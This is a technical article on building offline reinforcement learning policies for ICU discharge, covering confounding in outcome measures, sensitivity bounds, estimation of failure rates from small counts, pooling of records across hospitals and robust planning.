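Palliative care can make discharge look safer or more dangerous than it is. When a patient goes home to die, the discharge counts as a success if the outcome measure includes only readmissions. If the measure also includes deaths, the discharge counts as a failure, even though another day in intensive care would not have saved the patient. Developers who don't know which patients left for palliative care can't tell which way their estimate is biased.

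### Treatment that hides a risk

In the best-known case, published in 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared several machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. These patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients in the data, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well.

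Anyone who followed the rule would have sent these patients home and removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because the rule was readable and a clinician could see that it made no sense. Although a neural network was more accurate, they decided against using it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model that was accurate and readable. It had learned the same asthma pattern, and an expert could find and remove it.

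A discharge policy is partly protected against mistaking sick patients for safe ones, because it estimates the results of keeping and discharging separately. If intensive care keeps a fragile patient stable, that counts in favour of keeping them there. But the error can still arise from differences in the care patients receive after they leave. Suppose 50 frail patients leave intensive care from the same state. Forty go to a step-down unit, which has more nurses than an ordinary ward, and 5% of them fail. Ten go to the ordinary ward, and 30% of them fail. The records show five failures in 50, or 10%. If the state omits the destination and the hospital then sends all such patients to the ordinary ward, 30% will fail.

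### A gain that disappeared in 44,894 stroke patients

Confounding can also enter through the reward. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a preprint, examined this using Korean stroke registry data on 44,894 patients admitted to 20 large hospitals after a change in guidelines in 2018. The policies chose among six treatment strategies, mostly combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The study concerns which drugs patients should take, not when they should leave the hospital. The main outcome was the patient's score at three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

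Rhee tried five families of algorithms and 14 versions of the reward, but not every combination. The main algorithm was conservative Q-learning, which gives low values to actions that are rare in the records. The others were batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, the Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning, which imitates the clinicians. In a first test with the same reward for all five families, none showed a gain over the clinicians. Rhee then used a single version of conservative Q-learning to examine how prognosis affects the reward.

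With a standard reward, that policy beat the clinicians by an estimated 0.0069 (p = 0.048) using fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from old records. Rhee then added a penalty for early deterioration, defined as a rise of at least four points on a stroke severity scale within 72 hours, and the estimated gain grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the Rankin Scale is worth about 0.167 in these units, so even the larger gain is only about 0.06 of a point. But many readers would take a p-value of 0.0002 as strong evidence of an improvement.

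The next step, called residualisation, removes the part of the outcome that one could have predicted without knowing the treatment. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 baseline features, leaving out the treatments. The prediction for each patient came from a model trained on other patients, and the predictions explained 70% of the variation in scores. The new reward is

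$$r = -\frac{y - \hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

where $y$ is the patient's actual score and $\hat f(x_0)$ is the prediction from their baseline features $x_0$. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 3 earns +0.167. A patient with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2 earns −0.167, despite being in better health. Rhee treated the early-deterioration penalty in the same way, by subtracting each patient's predicted chance of deteriorating.

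| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Three months, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Standard, prognosis removed from final score | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from final score only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| With penalty, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
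| One year, standard | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
| One year, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

Removing prognosis from both parts reduced the gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee attributes this to reward-embedded confounding, in which severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, and a reward based on the raw outcome credits the policy for differences in severity. Rhee reports that confounding in the final score accounts for 218.6% of the fall. Removing prognosis from that score alone lowered the estimate by 0.0167, more than twice the overall fall of 0.0076. A share above 100% means the two adjustments interact, so it doesn't measure how much of the original gain was false.

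In theory, subtracting a baseline prediction shouldn't change the comparison between policies. Each patient has the same prediction under either policy, so it cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from the other's. If the estimate does change, the evaluation may have failed to separate severity from treatment, possibly because the policy's state had only 421 features and the prediction could adjust for information the state lacked.

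But in the three-month comparison, the residualised reward also dropped the standard reward's extra penalty for death and its bonus for near-complete recovery, and Rhee seems to have trained a new policy for each reward. The whole gain disappeared in the one-year comparison, which is cleaner because one version subtracts the same average score from everybody and the other subtracts an individual prediction.

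Residualisation can also remove too much. Baseline features predict which treatment a patient will get, so residualising on them can remove some of the treatment's real effect. When Rhee planted known effects in simulated outcomes, the method recovered 74% to 77% of them. A separate calculation gave a maximum loss of 27%. If the whole three-month gain of 0.0101 were real, a 27% loss would leave 0.0074, just inside the interval for the fully adjusted estimate. The three-month results don't rule out a real gain of 0.0101. The one-year results are harder to explain this way, because the same loss would reduce 0.0133 to 0.0097, far above the upper limit of 0.0040. All these intervals come from 15 training runs on overlapping groups of patients, so they may be too narrow.

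Rhee ran two further analyses without reinforcement learning. In a comparison of patients with and without statins, residualisation removed 75% of the apparent benefit. This comparison used the same predictions, so it isn't fully independent. A direct analysis of new ischaemic strokes found no significant reduction in any of the three treatment comparisons.

### Why an E-value of 18.37 gave no warning

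An E-value measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

If treated patients are twice as likely to recover as untreated patients, the E-value is about 3.4. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor that was 3.4 times as common among treated patients would also have to make recovery 3.4 times as likely.

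Rhee explains that E-values address confounding by factors missing from the records. The stroke policy's gain of 0.0101 had a high E-value of 18.37, but illness severity, which was in the records, still distorted the result through the reward.

Another problem is that the E-value formula requires a risk ratio, but the study estimated a difference in policy value. Rhee converted this gain into a ratio by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential, so the result depends on how consistent the gain was across training runs as well as on its size. When Rhee treated all 15 runs as independent instead of assuming three independent units, the E-value rose from 18 to 302, although the gain was the same. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high. A high E-value calculated this way would therefore offer little reassurance even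 against an unrecorded factor.

### The checklist and its limits

Rhee proposes six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Confirm the gain with fitted Q-evaluation.
2. If the evaluation reweights old records, make sure the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value.
4. Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Repeat the analysis with a method other than reinforcement learning.
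6. See whether the result holds across subgroups.

Rhee applied the list to three widely cited papers, including the AI Clinician paper, and found that none reported the first check or any of the last three. The stroke study itself failed the second check, with an effective sample size of 94 patients out of 44,894, so it relied on fitted Q-evaluation.

The checklist comes from one study, and nobody has validated it on other data. Its sole author, Rhee, works for a medical AI company. The registry covers large Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, so a policy has little to improve. Of the 421 features, 414 hardly changed between the two decisions, and six of the other seven recorded the treatment. The task was therefore close to a single decision, whereas an intensive care patient can change a lot between decisions.

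The fourth check is still worth running on a discharge policy, because the penalty for failure also covers risks that discharge timing doesn't change. The builders can predict each patient's risk from what was known on admission, subtract it from the outcome, and see whether the policy still appears to beat the clinicians. They should keep the policy and the other parts of the reward fixed, so that only the prediction changes.

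### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis can show how much a hidden factor of a given strength could distort the results, though no calculation can recover a factor that the records omit. Namkoong and colleagues set a limit, $\Gamma$, on how much the hidden factor can change the odds of a decision. If $\Gamma = 2$, a patient's odds of discharge can be at most twice those of another patient with the same recorded history.

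For a single decision to keep or discharge, their assumption gives a simple bound. Let $p$ be the failure rate among the patients who left, and $q$ the rate that those who stayed would have had if they had left too. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \le \Gamma\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the bedside example, 40 of the 200 patients left and $p$ was 7.5%. The failure rate from discharging all 200 could be as high as 12.7% if $\Gamma$ is 2, 24.6% if it is 5, and 37.3% if it is 10. Suppose keeping these patients is worth −5, the same as a 10% chance of a failed discharge. Discharging them all could then be worse than keeping them once $\Gamma$ exceeds about 1.5. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the design sensitivity.

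The right value of $\Gamma$ can't be estimated from the data, so Namkoong and colleagues advise asking the clinicians who make the decisions. For discharge, it may be very large. In the bedside example, the odds of leaving were 9 to 1 for patients who looked well and 1 to 39 for those who looked ill, so $\Gamma$ would have to be 351. The bound then allows a failure rate of up to 79%, which makes it almost uninformative. Such bounds work best when the hidden factor influences the decision only modestly, but a clinician's view of the patient may be the main reason for a discharge.

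Repeated decisions make the problem worse. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect and a hidden factor determines which half of the patients do well. With $\Gamma = 2$, patients who will do well get action A 59% of the time, and the others get it 41% of the time. After ten decisions, the records would show success for 97% of patients who always got A and 3% of those who never did, even with unlimited data.

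Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden factor affects only one known decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. In simulated data with $\Gamma$ set to 5, their bounds ranked antibiotics above no antibiotics until the assumed $\Gamma$ reached 5.6. With a cruder bound, the ranking became uncertain at 1.75. The assumption doesn't suit discharge, because clinicians reassess the patient on every round.

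Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow a hidden factor to affect every decision. Their method finds the lowest and highest policy values that fit both the records and an assumed limit, $\Gamma$, on how strongly the hidden factor affects decisions. As the number of records grows, the estimate converges to that range rather than a single value. To keep the range useful, they assume that past actions don't influence the hidden factor. It can be fixed, such as a patient's social circumstances, or vary independently at each step. A patient's appearance at the bedside fits neither case because it carries over from day to day and responds to treatment.

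Kallus and Zhou tested the method only on toy problems, a random walk and a nine-square grid. They recommend using such bounds to decide where to investigate further, collect more data or run a trial, not to replace these steps.

### Whether clinicians' decisions vary enough

Learning the effect of an action requires similar patients who received different actions. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) looked for such differences in treatment in the records of 33,779 intensive care patients with sepsis. They trained 81 models to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Only some of the models received data on the doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs that clinicians gave during that time.

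The doses made almost no difference to the accuracy of the predictions. Models trained with the doses did about as well when Park and colleagues replaced the doses with zeros or shuffled them between patients. A second set of models predicted the doses poorly from the patient's condition, especially for fluids, so these results can't be explained by the condition already determining the dose. Park and colleagues suggest that the doses varied, but not enough to cause measurable differences in outcome.

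They also warn that their models may not have used the doses well, or that filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike. Confounding could produce the same result. If sicker patients get more of a drug and the drug helps them, the two effects can cancel out, and the dose will seem to predict nothing. The study therefore doesn't show that the treatments have no effect, but it does suggest that the effect is hard to find in these records. Anyone who claims a large improvement from a policy trained on the same kind of data needs to explain where the signal came from.

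Discharging a patient is very different from keeping them in hospital, but clinicians may rarely disagree about which to do. The recorded data alone predicted most of the discharges in the Boston records. In states where nearly all patients stay or nearly all leave, too few received the other decision to allow a comparison. The useful cases are those where the decision could have gone either way and was decided by something unrelated to the patient's health. Comparing two similar patients may be fair if they were treated differently because different doctors were on duty, but not if one looked worse at the bedside.

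Researchers sometimes look for an outside influence that changes the decision without affecting the outcome in any other way. Rhee tried using each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants, but this failed because 10 of 28 patient characteristics were unbalanced between hospitals with different rates. The number of free beds might work for discharge, but the builders would have to check whether ward staff are also overworked when the hospital is full.

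### Checks on a discharge dataset

The builders can begin by counting how many patients in each state stayed, left, died in the unit, returned, and died after leaving. They should calculate the discharge failure rate only from patients who left directly from that state, and flag any state with many deaths but few failed discharges. A low rate based on patients who recovered first and left from another state does not show that leaving early is safe.

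Clinicians can read the full notes of every sick patient who left from a flagged state, since there should be few enough to make this practical. The notes may show that the patient looked better than their measurements, chose palliative care, moved to another hospital or went to a step-down unit. The builders can then recalculate the failure rate for each destination. If leaving looks safe mainly because of transfers or patients who received extra care, the policy should not rely on that result for patients going to an ordinary ward.

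Patients' earlier states can also indicate a risk that their current state does not. Lejarza and colleagues' policy recommended discharge for some patients who later died in hospital. The death rate of their current state was nearly the same as that of survivors, but they had come from states with higher death rates. If builders find such a difference, the state should include more of the patient's history.

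The builders should then find the $\Gamma$ at which each recommendation for a sick patient reverses. To judge whether that value is plausible, they can leave out a recorded variable, such as organ dysfunction, and measure how strongly it shifts the odds of discharge among patients who otherwise look the same. If an unrecorded factor no stronger than that variable would reverse the recommendation, the records are too weak to support it.

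Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove confounding. With 40 discharges, the 7.5% failure rate in the bedside example has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 4,000, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points, but the estimate stays centred on 7.5%, far below the 25% failure rate from discharging everybody. To correct the estimate, the hospital would have to run a trial or record new information, such as the clinician's bedside assessment, the reason for each discharge and the patient's destination.

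## Estimating failure rates from few discharges and planning for the worst plausible values

The discharge model of Lejarza and colleagues needs a failure rate for each of its 400 states. The simplest estimate is the number of failed discharges from a state divided by all discharges from it. If only 20 patients were discharged from a state, one more failure among them raises the estimate by five percentage points. Under their cost rule, with $g(UD) = 2$, a discharge with failure risk $p$ costs as much as $38p$ half-days of intensive care, so that one failure adds the equivalent of 1.9 half-days to the cost of discharge.

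### Lucky states

If all 400 states have the same true failure rate, 13%, and the records contain 20 discharges from each, the chance that a given state shows no failures is $0.87^{20}$, or about 6%. By luck alone, about 25 states will show no failures and another 74 or so will show only one.

Suppose also that keeping a patient costs 4.5 in every state. Discharge has an expected cost of $38 \times 0.13 = 4.94$, so keeping the patient is always the right decision. But in about 203 of the 400 states, the records contain two failures or fewer, so the estimated cost of discharge is 3.8 or less and the policy chooses it. Across those states, the model predicts that 7% of discharges will fail, but the true rate is 13%.

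The 400 estimates are right on average. The error comes from choosing among them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, expresses this as an inequality, where $X_a$ is the noisy estimate of the value of action $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a X_a\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the best action, and usually higher. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), a paper on data-driven decisions, credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with naming this effect the "optimizer's curse" and relates it to overfitting.

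The error can also spread to earlier decisions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a program can stop and receive 0, or move to a state with many actions whose rewards are noisy and average −0.1. One of those actions will probably look good by chance, so the program moves there when it should have stopped. In the discharge model, if discharge from one state looks better than it is by chance, keeping patients in hospital also looks better in any state that leads there. Chance errors can thus delay some discharges as well as hasten others.

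Lejarza and colleagues checked their estimates by predicting the number of transitions of each kind in records they had set aside. Over 50 random splits of the data, the median $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.974 for successful discharges, 0.947 for moves between states and only 0.845 for unsuccessful discharges, which matter most to safety. Even 0.845 may overstate the model's accuracy, because the check compared counts instead of rates. A state with 500 discharges will usually have more failures than one with ten, so the predicted counts can track the actual counts even if the model gives both states the wrong rate.

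Developers can also check how stable a policy's decisions are. *The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates a model many times from different samples of simulated patients, for whom the right point to intervene is known. Without statistical error, every estimated policy would intervene at the same level of health, but with too few observations the level varies between estimates. Developers of a discharge policy don't know the right point to intervene, but they can resample their patients a few hundred times and recompute the policy each time. If the recommendation for a state often switches between keep and discharge, there are too few records to support either.

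### Counting hospital deaths as failed discharges

Lejarza and colleagues changed the simple estimate to stop states where many patients die from looking safe to leave. They added in-hospital deaths to both the failures and the total. A deliberate change of this kind, which protects against one known way of being wrong, is a hedge. For state $x$ the formula is

$$P(UD \mid x, D) = \frac{R_x + M_x + H_x}{N_x + H_x}$$

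where $N_x$ is the number of discharges from the state, $R_x$ the readmissions within 30 days, $M_x$ the deaths outside hospital within 30 days, and $H_x$ the number of patients who died in hospital with $x$ as their last recorded state.

In an invented state with 40 discharges, two of which failed, and 60 deaths in the unit, the simple estimate of the failure rate is 2 in 40, or 5%, so discharge costs 1.9. The hedge adds the deaths to both counts, which makes the rate 62 in 100, or 62%, and the cost 23.6. Keeping a patient forever costs only 20, so the policy will never discharge anyone from this state. But the hedged cost exceeds 20 only if there are at least 41 deaths. With 20 deaths, the rate would be 37% and the cost 13.9, and the policy would still send patients to the ward even if they could not improve.

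The hedge assumes that everyone who died in hospital would also have failed after discharge. That is a safe assumption for a patient who died within hours despite full organ support, but less safe for one who died of an infection caught in the unit. If only half of the 60 would have failed, the rate would be 32% and the cost 12.2. The formula also leaves out patients who stayed, survived and moved to another state, although a policy of discharging everyone in the original state would have sent them to the ward too. The 62% is therefore only a rough warning and doesn't estimate that policy's failure rate.

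The hedge doesn't change the cost of keeping a patient, because in the model nobody dies in the unit. If 100 patients survived the next half-day in the unit, in addition to the 60 who died, the chance of dying during that half-day was 60 in 160, or 37.5%. If a death in the unit cost the same 40 as a failed discharge, including these deaths would add $0.95 \times 40 \times 0.375 = 14.25$ to the cost of keeping a patient. Keeping and discharging the patient would then both be bad options, which a clinician may need to know when deciding whether to continue treatment.

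The hedge also has no effect on a state with three discharges, no failures and no deaths. The estimated risk is still zero, so discharge carries no penalty. Some of these states may contain quite sick patients, because the formula assigns each death to the patient's last state. Someone who gets worse over two days may pass through three or four states before dying, but the death raises the discharge penalty only for the last one. This may be one reason the policy still recommended discharge for some patients who had improved briefly and later died in hospital.

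### Upper bounds for small counts

Three successful discharges are weak evidence that a state is safe, and a confidence bound can express how weak. If none of $n$ discharges failed, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the risk at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no failures in three discharges, the upper bound on the failure risk is 63%, and with none in 30 it is 9.5%. When there are some failures, the bound is the risk at which that many or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The table shows the cost rule applied to several cases.

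| Failures in discharges | Simple estimate | Cost of discharge | 95% upper bound | Cost at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 3 | 0% | 0 | 63.2% | 24.0 |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 0 | 13.9% | 5.3 |
| 0 in 30 | 0% | 0 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 1.9 | 21.6% | 8.2 |
| 2 in 40 | 5% | 1.9 | 14.9% | 5.7 |

A policy that uses the bounds won't discharge a patient if the records contain only three discharges, all with good outcomes, because the bound on the cost of discharging is then 24.0, which is more than the cost of keeping the patient forever. With five good outcomes and no bad ones, it would discharge a patient who cannot improve. It would need more evidence to discharge a patient who would benefit from waiting. If another half-day is known to reduce a patient's risk to 5%, waiting costs 2.8, and the policy discharges the patient immediately only if the records contain at least 40 discharges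 from the present state, all with good outcomes.

Pessimism means scoring an action by a cautious estimate, and being more cautious when there are fewer records of that action. Conservative Q-learning applies the same idea during training. Pessimism completely solves the problem in the example with 400 identical states. Even a state with no failures in 20 discharges now has a discharge cost of 5.3, above the 4.5 for keeping the patient, so the policy keeps everyone.

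A state with a true risk of 3% and only 20 recorded discharges can't have an upper bound on its estimated risk below 13.9%. The policy may therefore keep these patients in hospital even though they could safely leave. If clinicians follow its advice, the hospital will discharge few patients from that state, and the bound will stay high because there is little new data.

The last row of the table shows that a bound doesn't replace the hedge. For the state with 60 deaths, the bound on the risk is only 14.9%, because it is calculated from only the 40 patients who left. The bounds also account only for chance, not for confounding.

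Each of the 400 bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average as many as 20 could be too low, and the policy will tend to choose discharge in those states. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 400, which gives at least 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. This raises the bound for 0 failures in 30 discharges from 9.5% to 25.9%. To get back to 9.5%, a state would need 90 discharges without a failure, which is about the average number of discharges per state in the dataset, including the failed ones.

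### Borrowing from similar patients

Instead of assuming the worst about a state with few records, the builders can assume that it resembles other states until its own records show otherwise. Bayesian smoothing does this by adding imaginary patients. If a state has $f$ failures in $n$ discharges, and the builders add $m$ imaginary discharges with an average failure rate $\mu$, the new estimate is

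$$\hat p = \frac{f + m\mu}{n + m}$$

With 20 imaginary discharges added at a 13% failure rate, a state with no failures in 3 real discharges gets an estimated failure rate of 11.3% and a cost of 4.3. A state with no failures in 30 gets 5.2% and a cost of 2.0. The imaginary discharges affect the estimate less as real records accumulate.

Smoothing makes the estimates less extreme, but it doesn't always change the decisions. In the example with 400 identical states, it raises the estimated failure rate for a state with two failures in 20 discharges from 10% to 11.5%. That is still below 11.8%, the risk at which discharging and keeping a patient are equally good, so the policy makes the same 203 mistakes as before. The improvement is in the predicted failure rate for those discharges, which rises from 7% to 10%.

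The choice of $\mu$ also matters. An average over all discharges mostly describes fairly healthy patients, because they are the ones clinicians discharge. If a very sick state has only three discharges, all of which happened to go well, using that average would give it the risk of a typical healthy patient. If similar sick patients fail 40% of the time, the estimate should be about 35%, with a cost of 13.2, rather than 11.3%. The builders therefore need to smooth towards the average for states of similar severity. Where nearly all severe states have few discharges, clinicians may have to supply $\mu$.

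The transitions after keeping a patient need the same treatment, but with 400 possible next states instead of two outcomes. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) uses a Dirichlet distribution for this, which in effect adds imaginary transitions to every possible next state. With 400 states, it is a serious mistake to use the natural default of adding one to each. If the records contain 100 half-days in which patients in one very sick state were not discharged, the 400 imaginary transitions get 80% of the weight. The model then predicts that most of these patients will be in an almost random state 12 hours later, usually a healthier one. Adding 0.01 to each state instead gives the imaginary transitions less than 4% of the weight.

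Hospitals can also borrow from one another. Chen, Shi and Pu (2022), in *Data-pooling Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Healthcare Intervention*, developed a method that combines a small set of local records with a larger set from elsewhere. It needs only totals from the other hospital, not individual patients' records. For discharge, both hospitals would have to use the same definitions of the states. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

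$$\hat p = \lambda\,\hat p_{\text{own}} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat p_{\text{other}}$$

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N+n}\left(n + \frac{Nn\Delta}{\sqrt{(N+n)L/2 - \Delta^2 Nn}}\right)$$

$n$ is the number of local records and $N$ the number from elsewhere. $L$ is a logarithm that grows with the number of estimates and the confidence required. $\Delta$ is the most the two groups may differ, summed over all outcomes. If $\Delta$ is zero, the formula merges the records. Once $n$ reaches $L/(2\Delta^2)$, the method uses only the local records.

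The method was designed for a different decision, which is whom to follow up by phone or home visit after discharge. Chen and colleagues used 21,596 records from a teaching hospital in Asia. They treated 9,766 earlier patients as the outside group and built a simulator from the later ones, whom they divided into 146 classes. Each week for 50 weeks, the simulated hospital chose whom to follow up and learned from the results.

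| Method | Readmitted within 30 days | Shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 10.58% | 4,405 |
| All data merged | 9.98% | 4,095 |
| James–Stein, a standard smoothing method | 9.82% | 3,995 |
| Weighted pooling | 9.80% | 2,813 |
| Regression on patient features | 8.93% | 3,529 |

Weighted pooling reduced the shortfall, which counts the cost of both follow-ups and readmissions, by 36% compared with using local data alone. It had only slightly fewer readmissions than the simpler ways of combining records. The regression method had the fewest readmissions but a larger shortfall than weighted pooling, probably because it ordered more follow-ups. Chen and colleagues write that weighted pooling also had the lowest total cost, but a second regression method in their results had a lower one.

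Merging all the data did poorly at first because the best policy for the earlier patients as a group was to do no follow-up. The records from this large outside group outweighed the local ones, so more than half of the new patients did not get the best plan for them. Similarly, data from a hospital with well-staffed wards could make early discharge look safe for a hospital without them.

Weighting can leave much of this danger in place. Suppose a hospital has 20 discharges from a state, another hospital has 1,000, and their failure rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points. $\Delta$ is then 0.2, because the failure and success rates can each differ by 0.1. With $L$ set to 10, the formula gives the local records a weight of only 8%. If the true failure rates are 15% locally and 5% elsewhere, the pooled estimate will average 5.8%. The estimated cost of discharge is then 2.2 instead of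 5.7. The formula allows this much bias because its margin of error for 20 records is about 50 percentage points.

In the simulation, new patients arrived every week, so the local records gained weight and the bias faded. An offline dataset gains no new records, so $n$ and the bias stay fixed. Developers pooling records for a discharge policy could use the other hospital's data only where it raises the estimated risk, or add the largest plausible difference between the hospitals to the pooled rate. They would lose some of the benefit of pooling, but they would not discharge a patient merely because another hospital could do so safely.

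### Planning for the worst plausible numbers

An upper bound on the failure rate makes one action in one state look worse. Robust planning extends this caution to all the probabilities in the model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, starts from an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The aim is to find the policy that does best when the true probabilities are the worst in that set. With the costs of Lejarza and colleagues, the Bellman equation for the cost $J(x)$ of being in state $x$ becomes

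$$J(x) = \min\left\{\, 1 + 0.95 \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{x,K}} \sum_{x'} P(x')\,J(x'),\;\; 38 \max_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{x,D}} p \,\right\}$$

The first term is the cost of keeping the patient and the second is the cost of discharge. $\mathcal{U}_{x,K}$ and $\mathcal{U}_{x,D}$ are the plausible values for each action. A computer starts with a guess for every $J$. For each state, it moves as much probability as the set allows towards the next states with the highest costs, then picks the action with the lower cost. It repeats this until the costs stop changing. For discharge, the worst plausible value is the upper bound. If the set contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the policy's true cost is no higher than the computed one with at least 95% confidence.

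A less pessimistic alternative to planning for the worst case is to plan for, say, the worst 10% of plausible models. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, solving the problem one step at a time works only for the worst case, the best case or the average. Anything in between, including the worst 10%, requires a different method.

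The equation above uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, an assumption called rectangularity. This assumption makes the problem easy to solve but can be far too cautious. Suppose a patient must improve four times in a row to be ready for the ward, and each step has an estimated chance of 80%, with a lower bound of 70%. The chance of completing all four steps is 41% using the estimates and 24% using the lower bounds. But if the errors in the four estimates are independent, they are unlikely to all be that bad at once, and a reasonable lower bound for the whole sequence is about 32%. For ten independent estimates, the chance that all lie beyond their 95% bounds is about one in ten trillion.

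The errors may not be independent, because something that slows recovery in one state, such as old age, may slow it in others. A factor model allows for this by describing each state's transition probabilities as a mixture of a few shared patterns and applying the uncertainty to the patterns. If one pattern is worse than estimated, every state that depends on it gets worse by a corresponding amount, but the worst values are no longer set separately for each state.

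### A test on transfers into intensive care

*Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) tried both kinds of uncertainty on the opposite decision, when to move a ward patient into intensive care before an emergency. The researchers used 174,632 of 296,381 hospital stays at 21 hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a US health system. An automated score estimated each patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours, and the researchers divided it into ten levels, with 10 the sickest. Every six hours, a patient on the ward could move to another level, recover and go home, die, or "crash" and need an emergency transfer.

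If sicker patients have worse prospects on the ward and a few other conditions hold, the best policy in the model transfers everyone at or above a threshold level. Grand-Clément and colleagues also proved that planning for the worst case cannot raise this threshold. They state in the theorem that it must fall, but their proof allows it to stay the same. In their data, it fell from 6 to 5 under all three uncertainty sets they tried. They describe the cautious policy as slightly more aggressive, but in the hospital simulation this one-level drop increased the share of patients transferred early from 10.2% to 27.1%. The thresholds also depend heavily on the rewards, which the researchers chose themselves.

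They then simulated a whole hospital with limited ICU beds, using the worst-case probabilities. Two of the three uncertainty sets used eight shared patterns, one with narrow margins and one with margins obtained by resampling. The third treated each level separately. For comparison, the researchers drew 20 sets of probabilities at random from the 95% confidence intervals, which is the usual kind of sensitivity analysis.

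| Change to the transition probabilities | Relative change in hospital mortality |
|---|---|
| Random draws within the intervals | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most |
| Worst case, shared patterns, narrow margins | 18% to 23% higher |
| Worst case, shared patterns, resampled margins | 40% to 50% higher |
| Worst case, each level separately | 40% to 50% higher |

The estimates were precise to within roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points, but small errors raised mortality far more when they all pointed in a harmful direction than when they were random. Errors in random draws mostly cancel, so a model can pass a standard sensitivity analysis and still do badly if many estimates are wrong together. A discharge model with 20 patients in a state has much wider margins.

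The worst cases also need caution, because some probabilities in those built with shared patterns fell outside their 95% intervals. For the policy with threshold 5, five of the 130 probabilities fell outside with narrow margins and 20 with resampled margins. One of the 20 was about five times further from its estimate than the interval allowed. Treating each level separately kept every probability inside its interval, but oddly, the worst-case ICU occupancy then fell as the policy began to transfer the sickest patients early. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider separate treatment unrealistic, because it makes recovery less likely and death more likely at every level at once.

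### Which way caution pushes

The cautious policy transferred more patients because the model treated only the results of staying on the ward as uncertain. It fixed the risk of death with an early transfer at 0.09%, so any pessimism made waiting look worse relative to transfer.

In a discharge model, the same imbalance could send patients out too early. The borderline patient from earlier has a 10% risk now and a 50% chance of recovering to a 4% risk by the next step. The table shows what happens for this patient under the cost rule when the builders are pessimistic about different numbers.

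| Assumptions | Cost of discharge now | Cost of keeping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 3.80 | 3.28 | Keep |
| Chance of recovery 30% instead of 50% | 3.80 | 3.96 | Discharge |
| Failure risks 15% and 6% instead of 10% and 4% | 5.70 | 3.97 | Keep |
| Both changes | 5.70 | 4.92 | Keep |

In the second row, the builders have been cautious about whether intensive care will help but have used the estimated discharge risk without adjusting it. This leads to a discharge, whereas using the best estimates for both would have kept the patient in intensive care. The builders should apply the same standard of evidence to both actions. This will usually widen the margins more for discharge, because most states have many more records of keeping patients than of discharging them. Neither margin will cover deaths in the unit, which the model leaves out.

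Grand-Clément and colleagues found that planning for the worst plausible values of the same uncertain probabilities led to more transfers when the aim was the best result for one patient, but fewer when the aim was to avoid overfilling the ICU. They considered a hospital that wants to keep average ICU occupancy below 72%. On the best estimates, it would choose threshold 5, but occupancy would then reach 74.0% in the worst case. Planning for the worst case, it would choose threshold 6, which transfers fewer patients, with an occupancy of 71.9%.

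A discharge policy that keeps patients longer also fills beds. In the hospital simulation, when someone needed intensive care and no bed was free, the patient with the least time left in the ICU was discharged to make room. The researchers set the readmission rate for these forced discharges 15% higher than for ordinary ones, based on earlier work by Chan and colleagues. A model that considers one patient at a time doesn't count these readmissions, so a policy can look safer for each patient while forcing others out early. Developers can measure how often this happens by running the cautious policy in a simulation of the whole unit, with its actual number of beds, and counting the forced discharges.

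## Training a policy that stays close to what clinicians have tried

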